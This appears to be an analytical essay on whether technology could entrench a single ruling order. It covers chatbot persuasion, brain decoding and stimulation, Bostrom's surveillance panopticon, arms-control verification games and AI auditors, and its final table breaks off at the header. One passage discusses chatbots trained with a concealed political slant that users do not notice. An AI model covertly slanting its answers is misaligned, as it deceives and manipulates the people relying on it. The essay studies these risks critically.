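Persuasion by chatbots might last longer under censorship, depending on why it fades. Censorship would help a ruler a great deal if people return to their old opinions because they hear the other side again, but it would change little if they simply forget the chatbot's claims and return to opinions rooted in their own lives. None of the four persuasion studies separates these explanations, and all of them took place in Britain or the United States, where people could easily find opposing arguments online.

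Some governments are moving towards the necessary isolation. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026) reports that authoritarian governments have stepped up their efforts to separate people from the global internet. Isolating people in this way for months as an experiment would be unethical, so the best evidence would have to come from comparing regions before and after such a cut-off, and from surveys that people answer honestly despite being frightened.

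Isolation would also remove many of the people who check facts. Since inaccurate claims in the debater study persuaded about as well as accurate ones, a ruler without critics could let a chatbot say almost anything about distant events. People would still resist false claims about the price of bread, because they can check those themselves.

### One slant in every chatbot

Controlling every chatbot's training data would probably persuade people more slowly than argument. Velez and colleagues had to insert an opinion into conversations about other things, but a model with a slant from training can express it whenever someone asks about history, law or the news. Users would see no sudden intrusion, because the model need not raise politics unprompted. Velez and colleagues expect outside auditors to detect a broad slant more easily, because it affects more answers. But auditors need an independent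 model or archive for comparison, and there might be none under a singleton.

If people continued to ask chatbots about politics as rarely as they do now, the slant would reach few of them in its strongest form. That could change if chatbots replaced textbooks, search engines and newspapers, because even people with no interest in politics would then get most of their background knowledge from chatbots. People who grew up with slanted chatbots might never form the opinions that a persuader would otherwise have to change. No experiment has followed anyone under these conditions. The longest test of a slanted chatbot so far lasted eight weeks, and its participants were adults who had formed their political views elsewhere.

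## Reading and altering the brain: what can be done now

People can ignore a chatbot or lie to it. Literal mind control would remove that choice by reading or changing thoughts directly in the brain. Researchers have made much more progress in reading thoughts than in changing them.

The CIA tried to read and alter minds during the Cold War. In 1953 it began the MKUltra programme, partly because American officials feared that communist countries had learned to brainwash prisoners. It paid for 149 projects on drugs, hypnosis, electric shocks and similar methods, and some of the subjects did not know they were taking part. Frank Olson, an army scientist, fell to his death from a hotel window nine days after a CIA chemist secretly gave him LSD. In Montreal the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron used drugged sleep and intensive electroshock to break down patients' habits of mind, then played them recorded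 messages for weeks to create new ones. Some patients permanently lost memories, but Cameron never managed to give anyone the new habits he intended.

The surviving records describe no reliable truth drug and no way to make people carry out orders against their will. They are incomplete, because in 1973 the CIA's director ordered staff to destroy most of the files. But the CIA kept relying on the polygraph, which it would have been very unlikely to do if it had a working truth drug.

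### Training a decoder

To translate brain activity into words, researchers usually train software separately for each person, because no general method exists. They record the person's brain activity during a task with known content, such as listening to a story, and train the software to link the recordings to the words.

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas did this with fMRI, the blood-oxygen scans that also feature in lie detection research. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023). To decode a new scan, a language model suggests possible wordings, and a second model predicts how that person's brain would respond to each. In simplified form, the decoder looks for the words $w$ that maximise

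$$p(r \mid w)\, p(w)$$

Here $r$ is the recorded activity, $p(r \mid w)$ measures how well the words $w$ explain it, and $p(w)$ is how likely the words are as ordinary English. Only $p(r \mid w)$ depends on the person's brain. A fluent sentence therefore does not prove that the machine has read anything, because the language model would produce fluent sentences whatever the recording contained.

The decoder closely matched the intended meaning about half the time, according to UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023). When a participant heard a speaker say they didn't have a driver's licence yet, the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet." Its exact wording was nearly always wrong, with a word error rate of 92% to 94% according to Matuschak's reading notes. The researchers could also tell which of five short stories a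 participant was silently imagining.

A decoder trained on one person did not work on another, and participants could defeat it by silently naming animals. Tang and Huth have since weakened the first protection with software that maps a new person's brain activity onto that of somebody already in the training data (Airhart 2025, *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*). The new person only has to watch silent films in the scanner for about an hour. Thinking about something else still defeats the decoder, and moving one's head presumably would too. An interrogator could threaten a prisoner who did either, but would have to work out whether a failed scan was caused by resistance or a bad recording.

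### Inner speech from implants

Electrodes inside the brain get a much clearer signal. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues, 2026) reports that when paralysed people try to speak aloud, the best implant gets only 2.5% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000. But trying to speak is a deliberate act, so decoding it reveals little that the person wants to hide.

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied words that people only say to themselves. Their four participants had lost intelligible speech to a stroke or to ALS, which destroys the nerves controlling movement, and already had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. Inner speech produced a weaker version of the brain activity seen when they tried to speak. Three participants silently said sentences the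 researchers gave them, and a decoder turned their brain activity into text in real time. The decoder got 14% to 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26% to 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which only two participants tried.

To get closer to private thought, Kunz and colleagues set tasks that encourage inner speech without asking for it. The decoded numbers tended to rise as two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen. The decoder produced more words when people were asked to think about something like a favourite film quote than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. It could not recover complete, intelligible sentences from anyone's free thought. Better electrodes might change that, although some thinking may not use words.

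Kunz and colleagues also tested ways to protect the user's privacy. One decoder ignored inner speech until the user silently said a keyword, which it detected with 98.75% accuracy in one participant. But this protects users only to the extent that they control the software. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could also read inner speech better than chance, so a government with an implant's raw data might learn some of the wearer's inner speech without their help.

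Very few people have implants that could be used this way. The implant company Neuralink reported more than 30 participants in November 2026, when American regulators cleared its first pivotal trial, a large trial that can lead to approval for sale. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the trial may be open to people with ALS. More than a million people have cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, and roughly 200,000 have received electrodes for deep brain stimulation, but neither kind of device can decode speech.

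### Reading without surgery

To screen a population, a ruler would need a method that works from outside the skull. The most accurate such method for decoding text is magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, recorded 35 volunteers as they typed sentences they had just memorised. Their system, Brain2Qwerty, got 29% of characters wrong on average with MEG, and 65% with EEG, which is far cheaper.

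Meta, whose researchers helped to develop the system, announced a second version in June 2026. Nine volunteers had each typed for about ten hours in the scanner. The new version got 61% of words right on average and 78% for the best participant, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026). Unlike the first version, it does not need the exact time of each keypress, according to i-SCOOP's *Brain2Qwerty v2 turns brain activity into typed sentences*. *Text Without Typing* reports that training on all nine people together cut the median word error rate by more than a quarter compared with training on each person separately. Future systems may therefore need less data from each new person. But the scanner fills a room, and the system reads sentences that people have already revealed by typing them.

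Decoding what people hear is a closer test of mind reading, because listeners do not have to move. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) reports 88% as the best word error rate for full sentences. Some of the earlier progress was also illusory. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) replaced the brain recordings in an influential method with artificial signals. Its accuracy on the 50 most common words fell only from 22.3% to 22.0%. The software had been using the overlap between neighbouring stretches of recording to work out how long each word lasted, then guessing the word from its duration.

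After Jayalath and Parker Jones removed this clue, their own system got 65.6% of words wrong from one recording of each word, and 36.6% wrong from five. That is a real improvement, but the system chose from only 92 words and was given each word's start time. It also relied on a volunteer who had spent about 80 hours in the scanner.

Private thought is harder to decode. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Jain (2026) points out that nobody can collect recordings of a spontaneous inner monologue with a correct transcript, because nobody else can check what the person was thinking. Lie detection research has the same shortage of ground truth. Jain used silent reading as a substitute and recorded about 49 hours of one person's EEG. The decoder identified words better than chance and was still improving as data was added. A state could collect far more data than a laboratory, but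 it still could not label a citizen's disloyal thoughts correctly.

### Headsets at work

Some employers already use EEG in a much simpler way. In 2018 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese companies were putting sensors in workers' caps to look for fatigue, anxiety and anger. An official at a power company in Zhejiang province credited the caps with about 2 billion yuan in extra profit over four years. The official's statement is very weak evidence that the caps caused the increase, since many other things affect a power company's profits.

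EEG headsets can detect drowsiness reasonably well, because slow brain waves strengthen as people get sleepy. Mining companies have used them to warn tired truck drivers. EEG can also give a rough measure of mental effort and, as in the concealed information test, show that someone recognises a picture or a name. Emotions are harder to measure, partly because muscles in the face and jaw produce electrical signals that can swamp the brain's. Even a perfect stress detector would not show whether a worker was upset about the government, the foreman or a sick child.

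A ruler could narrow down the cause of a reaction by showing everybody the same political message and comparing their responses. Earbuds with EEG sensors might allow this during ordinary phone use. But disgust could be a reaction to the message, the messenger or the interruption, and the base-rate problem would apply too.

### Changing moods and impulses

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons insert thin wires into the brain and connect them to a battery pack in the chest, which typically sends more than 100 electrical pulses a second. Doctors mainly use the technique to treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, but it can also alter mood within seconds. In 1999 the neurologist Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues in Paris described a woman with Parkinson's who had never been depressed. When they stimulated one spot, she began to cry and said she no longer wanted to live. She recovered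 within about 90 seconds after they turned off the current.

Deep brain stimulation can also change a person's tastes. Mariska Mantione and colleagues in Amsterdam reported in 2014 that a man receiving it for obsessive-compulsive disorder had developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music, which disappeared whenever the stimulator's battery ran down. His doctors had not intended this effect and would not have known how to produce it deliberately.

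Deliberate changes are much less reliable. In a trial that Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues published in 2017, surgeons implanted electrodes in 90 people with severe depression but left the current off in a third of them. After six months, 20% of those receiving stimulation had improved substantially, compared with 17% of the others. Tailoring the stimulation to each patient may work better. In 2021 doctors in San Francisco reported success with a device that detected one woman's pattern of severe symptoms and responded with a pulse, but they had first spent days testing different sites in her brain.

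In a 2009 study, Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients during surgery. Stimulating one area gave patients an urge to move, and with a stronger current some believed they had moved when they had not. This is perhaps the closest anyone has come to creating a belief electrically, but the belief was momentary and concerned only the patient's own body.

Magnetic stimulation needs no surgery. A coil held against the head sends pulses that induce small currents in the outer few centimetres of the brain, and psychiatrists use repeated sessions to treat depression. In 2016 Colin Holbrook and colleagues reported an experiment in which they asked 38 volunteers to think about death and used magnetic stimulation to dampen activity in one brain region in some of them. Those who received the full treatment then expressed about a third less belief in God, angels and heaven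 than the others. If the result is right, stimulation can weaken a belief at least briefly, but one session with so few people is weak evidence.

Drugs are the easiest method to use on a large population, and they can alter impulses. In a 2010 study of 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in 17% of those taking drugs that imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and in 7% of the rest. Attempts to produce a useful attitude, such as trust, have been less successful. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues found that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting with money, but a 2020 replication with 677 participants found no overall effect.

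Soviet psychiatrists forced powerful drugs on dissidents. The mathematician Leonid Plyushch spent more than two years in a psychiatric hospital, where antipsychotic drugs left him barely able to read or write. He reached France in 1976 and continued to criticise the Soviet government. The drugs had silenced him without changing his views, but silencing him was probably enough for the authorities.

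### Why nobody can install a belief

An electrode stimulates whatever cells are near it, a magnetic coil affects a wider patch, and a drug spreads through the whole brain. All three can strengthen or weaken a general process such as fear, pleasure or self-restraint. A belief like "the president is honest" is more specific. It depends on what a person associates with the president and with honesty, and Mantegna and colleagues note that the brain activity representing word meanings is spread over most of the brain's outer layer. The pattern also differs between people.

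To write a chosen belief into someone's brain, an operator would therefore have to find out how that person's brain represents it, then change many connections without disturbing other memories. Decoders cannot yet read such a belief, and no existing stimulator could make the changes. A cruder method would be to cause pleasure whenever the person saw the president's face. That might make them like the president, but people can like someone they think is dishonest.

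### Would brain implants make dictatorship permanent?

Rafferty (2021), in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, argues that brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain directly to a machine, could make totalitarian rule last indefinitely. The argument has five steps:

1. Interfaces will reveal dissent that people hide, including dissent among party officials.
2. Stimulation will punish disloyal thoughts or prevent them from forming.
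3. Dictators who use the technology will be safe from revolts and coups, while nuclear weapons protect them from invasion.
4. Other dictators will adopt it in order to survive.
5. Democracies will still collapse occasionally, but dictatorships never will, so eventually every country will be a dictatorship.

The evidence so far is against the first two steps. Rafferty expects interfaces to detect dissent "without fail", but even implants cannot turn free thought into intelligible sentences. To support the claim that stimulation can trigger and suppress emotions, Rafferty cites a 1969 book by the physiologist José Delgado, who put electrodes in the brains of animals and patients. Delgado was right about emotions, but he wrote in the same book that electricity could not change a person's political ideology or national loyalties.

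A weaker version of the second step needs no mind reading. An implant could cause pain whenever a camera saw its wearer join a protest. This is much closer to existing technology, but a locked electric belt could do the same, and American guards have used remote-controlled stun belts on prisoners since the 1990s. The wearer could not take off an implant, but fitting it would require surgery. If 1,000 surgical robots each operated on ten people a day, a country of 16 million would take more than four years to finish, and everyone still waiting would have a strong reason to rebel.

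Implanting a few hundred generals and ministers, the people a ruler most needs to control, would be far quicker. But they command the soldiers, and ordering them to have brain surgery might provoke the coup that the implants were meant to prevent. Rafferty would presumably answer that people will already have bought interfaces for convenience, and the government can take over the devices. That route is more plausible, if large numbers of healthy people ever want them.

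The third step also requires trustworthy operators, because whoever controls the implants could turn them against the ruler. Rafferty acknowledges that hackers or an electromagnetic pulse might disable the implants. The fourth step is reasonable if the technology works, since few dictators would turn down protection from coups.

The fifth step depends on dictatorships never falling. Let $p$ be the chance that a free country becomes a dictatorship in a given year, and $q$ the chance that a dictatorship becomes free again. If both chances stay constant, the share of countries that are free settles at

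$$F = \frac{q}{p+q}$$

The table shows the result when $p$ is 0.5%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes free | Long-run share of free countries |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 2% |
| 0 | 0% |

With no chance of recovery, half the free countries would lose their freedom in about 138 years, and eventually all of them would. With even a small chance, some countries would always be free, although at 0.01% there would be very few. Rafferty's conclusion is therefore too absolute, but an interface that made dictatorships last much longer would still be a disaster, even if it didn't make them permanent.

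Rafferty predicts many permanent dictatorships, each too secure for the others to overthrow, so even if every step of the argument held, the result would not be a singleton. Brain control could therefore make a singleton harder to form by conquest or subversion, but also much harder to remove once it existed.

### Legal protection of brain data

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court applied the amendment against Emotiv, an American company that sells EEG headsets. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, had bought a headset and objected to the company keeping recordings of his brain activity. The court ordered Emotiv to delete them. A more detailed bill on neurotechnology passed Chile's Senate in 2021 but was still before the lower house in 2024.

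The US states of Colorado and California added brain data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws mostly regulate companies. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer there could still monitor drivers for drowsiness but not for anger.

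UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. In it, they ask governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warn against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity.

Rafferty doubts that legal limits would survive a crisis, and a dictator who controlled the courts could ignore them. The limits may matter more before a dictator takes power. A government can take over only the devices people already use and the recordings companies have kept, so strict rules on consumer headsets now would leave a future dictator with less to seize.

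## Monitoring by agreement: how rival powers might accept a single order

A dictator could impose a singleton by taking over people's headsets, but rival states could also form one by agreement. Agreement is hard while each state suspects the others of planning to cheat.

Some promises are easy to check. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that parents need no special equipment to find out whether a child has brushed their teeth. Governments, however, had to build many tools to control nuclear arms.

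### A game with two states

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have agreed to give up a weapon. Each can keep the agreement or secretly build the weapon. The numbers, which are invented, show how much each outcome is worth to A and then to B.

| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without monitoring, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

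Now suppose that inspectors have a chance $p$ of discovering a secret programme early enough for the other state to rearm. A cheater who is caught ends up in an arms race and gets 1 instead of 5. Cheating against an honest rival is then worth $5(1-p) + p$, or $5 - 4p$, on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating pays only while $p$ is below 50%. More generally, let $T$ be the value of cheating undetected, $R$ the value of an agreement that both sides keep, and $D$ the value of being caught. The threshold is

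$$p^* = \frac{T - R}{T - D}$$

| Situation (with $R = 3$) | $T$ | $D$ | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| Sanctions on a state caught cheating | 5 | −3 | 25% |
| Weapon that gives a decisive lead | 21 | 1 | 90% |
| Decisive weapon and sanctions | 21 | −3 | 75% |

Agreements are therefore hardest to sustain for technologies that could make one state supreme. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for monitoring AI agreements, makes a similar point about the United States and China. It says that the rules they negotiate will probably depend largely on what they can verify, and that checks may have to withstand determined evasion if secret cheating could bring a strategic advantage.

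Slow projects are easier to police than fast ones. If inspectors have a 20% chance each year of finding a secret programme, they have a 67% chance of finding one that takes five years.

Even with monitoring, rivals need some trust in each other. A state that expects its rival to cheat still does better to arm, because the inspectors might miss the rival's programme. With $p$ at 60%, a state gains by keeping the agreement only if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to keep it too. With $p$ at 90%, about 6% is enough. False alarms increase the trust required. If there is a chance $f$ that a mistaken accusation wrecks an agreement that both sides are keeping, the 50% threshold rises to $(1+f)/2$.

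Inspections can also expose military and commercial secrets. In this game, a state that would lose 2 points or more that way has no reason to sign. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) argues that investing in verification now could reduce these losses and security concerns, and so affect which agreements are politically possible later.

Rival powers have accepted inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the treaty ended in 2019. If the accusation was correct, the risk of detection did not deter Russia, perhaps because the main penalty was losing a treaty it no longer valued.

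### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

States might accept far more monitoring if they thought the alternative was catastrophe. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If people could have made such bombs with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, many cities would probably have been destroyed by now.

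The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

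- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The remedy depends on the kind of danger.

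| Danger | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A few people can cause mass destruction | Easily made nuclear bombs | Intense surveillance, with global governance to compel reluctant states |
| Powerful states gain by attacking | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Global governance |
| Many people each gain by doing slight damage | Much worse global warming | Global governance |
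| A technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Greater caution, if everyone exercises it |

Surveillance of citizens is central only to the first danger. Bostrom thinks it might make arms treaties easier to verify, but finds it equally plausible that stronger domestic control would worsen conflict between states. The bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. Surveillance may therefore make an agreed world order seem more necessary without making it easier to negotiate.

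Changing people's motives would do little about the first danger unless it reached almost everybody. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude how many such people a new weapon would require. Halving the group covers only $\log_{10} 2$, or about 0.3, of an order of magnitude, which is 5% to 10% of the range if the possibilities span three to six orders.

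### The high-tech panopticon

To show what sufficient surveillance might involve, Bostrom imagines a system with deliberately Orwellian names. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

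Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion for 8 billion people, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. The $140 is an assumed future price, not an estimate of the cost today.

It would also need about 4 million full-time officers to review cases, if the software flagged each person once a month and each review took five minutes. Accuracy is a harder problem. Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million may belong to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide. He also predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even to meet that ratio, a detector would have to catch nearly all the plotters and wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000.

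Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He does not judge in the paper whether either would be good on balance. In a TED talk quoted by Futurism, he acknowledged "huge downsides and indeed massive risks" in both.

Bostrom argues against waiting for a clear threat, since building such a system would take years and a new weapon might spread within days. His main evidence that states may not act in time is the Cold War. Everyone accepted that nuclear war was a danger, and disarmament could have saved over $10 trillion, but decades of effort achieved only limited reductions. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism". One safeguard would be to require permission from several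 independent parties before anyone could use it.

The argument also does not depend on consent. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose safety measures on everyone else would be enough.

### Whether the cure is worse

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that surveillance may lead gradually to totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so enlarges the apocalyptic residual. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth, but a novel is not evidence that this happens often. The effect should also be small by Bostrom's own arithmetic, because if halving the number of would-be destroyers barely reduces the risk, doubling it should barely increase the risk.

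Ćirković also proposes mapping how technologies depend on one another, so that researchers can identify the most dangerous inventions ("black balls") in advance and avoid developing them. This would be much less oppressive than a panopticon, but a public map could help people who want to build those inventions.

A more basic objection is that a government able to prevent disasters may not do so. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a panopticon would probably do more harm than good even if preventing catastrophe were the only goal. In the comments, the essayist gives the example of farm subsidies, which nearly every country still pays even though economists have long known they are wasteful. A state with total surveillance might ignore pandemics or even create them to stay in power. Cheap vaccines and protective equipment, meanwhile,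 could make surveillance unnecessary.

Readers replied that Bostrom analyses the panopticon more than he recommends it. They added that a black ball is by definition something ordinary defences cannot handle, and that an attacker needs to succeed only once, whereas a defence has to work everywhere. The point about definitions defends Bostrom's logic but is no reason to think such a technology exists.

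Some evidence suggests that killing has not become as easy as Bostrom fears. The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who found that the lethality of weapons rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. But he also found that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams. This is reassuring about guns and bombs, but less so about a virus, which spreads at no further cost to the attacker.

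Bostrom responds to the worry about totalitarianism by saying that a careful surveillance project started in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one started in a panic. That is possible, but the careful project would also give a future tyrant a finished system, and a world order that went bad might then be very hard to remove.

### A moral code that enforces itself

A singleton might also form without any government, through the kind of moral code Bostrom describes, whose followers favour one another. Whether it spreads depends on how well followers can recognise outsiders. Let $x$ be the share of people who follow the code, $b$ the benefit of being treated as a follower by everyone who does, and $c$ the cost of obeying it. If an outsider has a chance $m$ of passing for a follower, joining pays when

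$$x > \frac{c}{b(1-m)}$$

Suppose $b$ is 4 and $c$ is 1. If followers can always spot outsiders, joining pays once a quarter of the population has joined. If outsiders pass as followers half the time, half the population must have joined first, and if they pass three-quarters of the time, joining never pays. Better monitoring would let a much smaller group start the process, though that group would still need some other reason to begin.

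The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked partly in this way. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. But the formula works just as well for spreading a harmful code, such as one that tells people to persecute a minority, provided that followers reward one another enough.

### Lie detection between leaders

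Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether a leader plans to attack. With a reliable lie detector, two leaders could ask each other whether they had hidden weapons or intended to break an agreement. The test might reveal fewer technical secrets than letting foreign inspectors into every laboratory. It would also address the fear that its rival will cheat, which leads an honest state to arm.

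Real lie detectors are right only about 75% of the time, and often less outside the laboratory. Suppose one leader thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is cheating. If the other passes a test that is 75% accurate for both liars and honest people, the suspicion falls to about 8%, which is useful. But if both leaders were tested and either one failing ended the agreement, two honest leaders would lose it 44% of the time. A failed test would work better as a reason to send inspectors than as proof of cheating.

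Even a perfect lie detector would leave gaps. Officials could hide a secret programme from a leader, who would then deny it sincerely. A leader's sincere promise is also no evidence of what the next leader will do. Nuclear deterrence partly depends on rivals not knowing whether a leader would retaliate. A leader who privately would not retaliate could hardly agree to answer that question, and an opponent might take a refusal as an admission. Both sides would therefore have to agree on the list of questions and trust whoever ran the machine.

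### AI as a trusted go-between

AI might check whether one side is keeping a promise without revealing that side's secrets to the other. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes how this could work. Two organisations hire an AI auditor and agree which questions it should answer. The auditor examines all of one organisation's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then reports its conclusions to both sides, including whether anyone seems to have tried to mislead it, and its operators delete the data.

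Forethought considers this harder than most of its other proposals, which include AI negotiators and cheap arbitration. The auditor would have to be extremely reliable, and a dishonest state could give it false records. Both sides would also need proof that the computer was running the agreed program and could not leak the information it received. Forethought suggests starting with legal and financial audits or checks on suppliers, and expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses. ARIA plans to fund work on secure coordination between AI agents and offer multi-million-pound prizes through *Scaling Trust*, a British government research programme.

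Another of Forethought's designs would use AI to monitor those in power. The AI would compare an institution's internal records with its public claims and report discrepancies to an oversight body, without showing anyone the full records. States joining a single world order would need something like this, since they would be giving power to a central agency that might break its own promises.

The same tools could help people plot a coup. Like rival states, conspirators fear that one of them will betray the others, and a confidential auditor could let them check one another before anyone took a serious risk. Forethought warns of this, and of similar use by crime rings and companies colluding to fix prices. It therefore prefers what it calls "defence-favoured" versions, such as open tools for group decision-making, which are less useful to plotters.

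Forethought still expects some of these technologies to do more good than harm, partly because they could help the rest of society organise against plotters. It also argues that somebody will build them anyway, so careful people should start early. That is a good reason to influence the design but a weaker one to speed up the technology. Forethought says it does not yet know which versions are best.

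### How far away such an order is

No international body can yet inspect every country and compel it to obey. Bostrom sees a much faster trend towards states monitoring their own citizens than towards effective global governance.

Negotiation can be slow even when everyone agrees the stakes are large. Bostrom points out that holdouts and domestic opposition can delay an agreement for decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

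A singleton would also need the power to act on what inspectors find. In 1992 international inspectors discovered that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match what they found. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The monitoring had worked, but no authority was both able and willing to stop the programme.

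The United States proposed such an authority for nuclear weapons in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Better monitoring might have shortened the dangerous period in between, though one side would still have had to make its concession before the other.

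## Putting the tools together: could control become permanent?

A world order that states joined by agreement could still turn oppressive, and those states might then be unable to leave. It is hard to judge whether its rulers could keep power forever, because no world order has existed. The nearest precedents are the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which tried to control nearly all of life. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan thinks these regimes ended mostly because the world was lucky, rather than because such regimes cannot last.

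### Why totalitarian regimes ended

Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and fell only to foreign armies. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks a less aggressive foreign policy would have kept him in power for life. Stalin and Mao were less expansionist and ruled until they died, but their successors relaxed control. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's forced labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms snowballed, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had dissolved.

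Poverty does not explain the timing of the reforms. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. Caplan concludes that new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. They had lost faith partly because freer countries were richer, and senior officials were the people most likely to travel and see this.

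A regime can protect its officials' beliefs by shutting out the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then stops learning from abroad and falls behind rivals who may eventually be able to overthrow it. Caplan called this the "totalitarian dilemma" in an early summary on Econlib (2005). A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no better country to compare it with and it would have no rivals. A world divided among a few totalitarian states would be almost as safe for the rulers, since each state would only have to keep up with others as stagnant as itself.

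All this rests on a handful of cases, and Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. North Korea shows that a regime can solve the problem of succession without any new technology. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice, while bordering a much richer South Korea.

### What each tool could do about it

The table sets the causes against the tools that might remove them. Caplan treats popular revolt as the least important of the four.

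| Cause | Tool | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| A reformer inherits power | Lie detection, brain scans | Lie detectors are right about 75% of the time, and no scanner can read free thought |
| Senior officials stop believing | Ranked feeds, chatbots, censorship | One conversation can shift opinions by several points, but most of the effect fades within months |
| Rival states set an example or invade | Blocking foreign information | This can hide the example but cannot stop an army |
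| The public revolts | Surveillance | Face recognition probably reduced surges of unrest in China |

Of these tools, surveillance has the best record, but Caplan doubts that it would make totalitarian regimes last longer. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet public afraid. The threat to the regime came from secret sceptics within the party, and cameras do little to expose them. He suggests that brain scans might one day do so, but at present the tools that could are among the least reliable.

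Even a poor test could help a regime over many successions. Suppose each leader rules for 20 years, one candidate in ten is a secret reformer, and any reformer who takes power ends the regime. In 1,000 years there are 50 successions. If $r$ is the chance that a new leader is a reformer, the chance that the regime survives them all is

$$(1-r)^{50}$$

| Test for candidates | Reformers among those who pass | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Time until half of such regimes have fallen |
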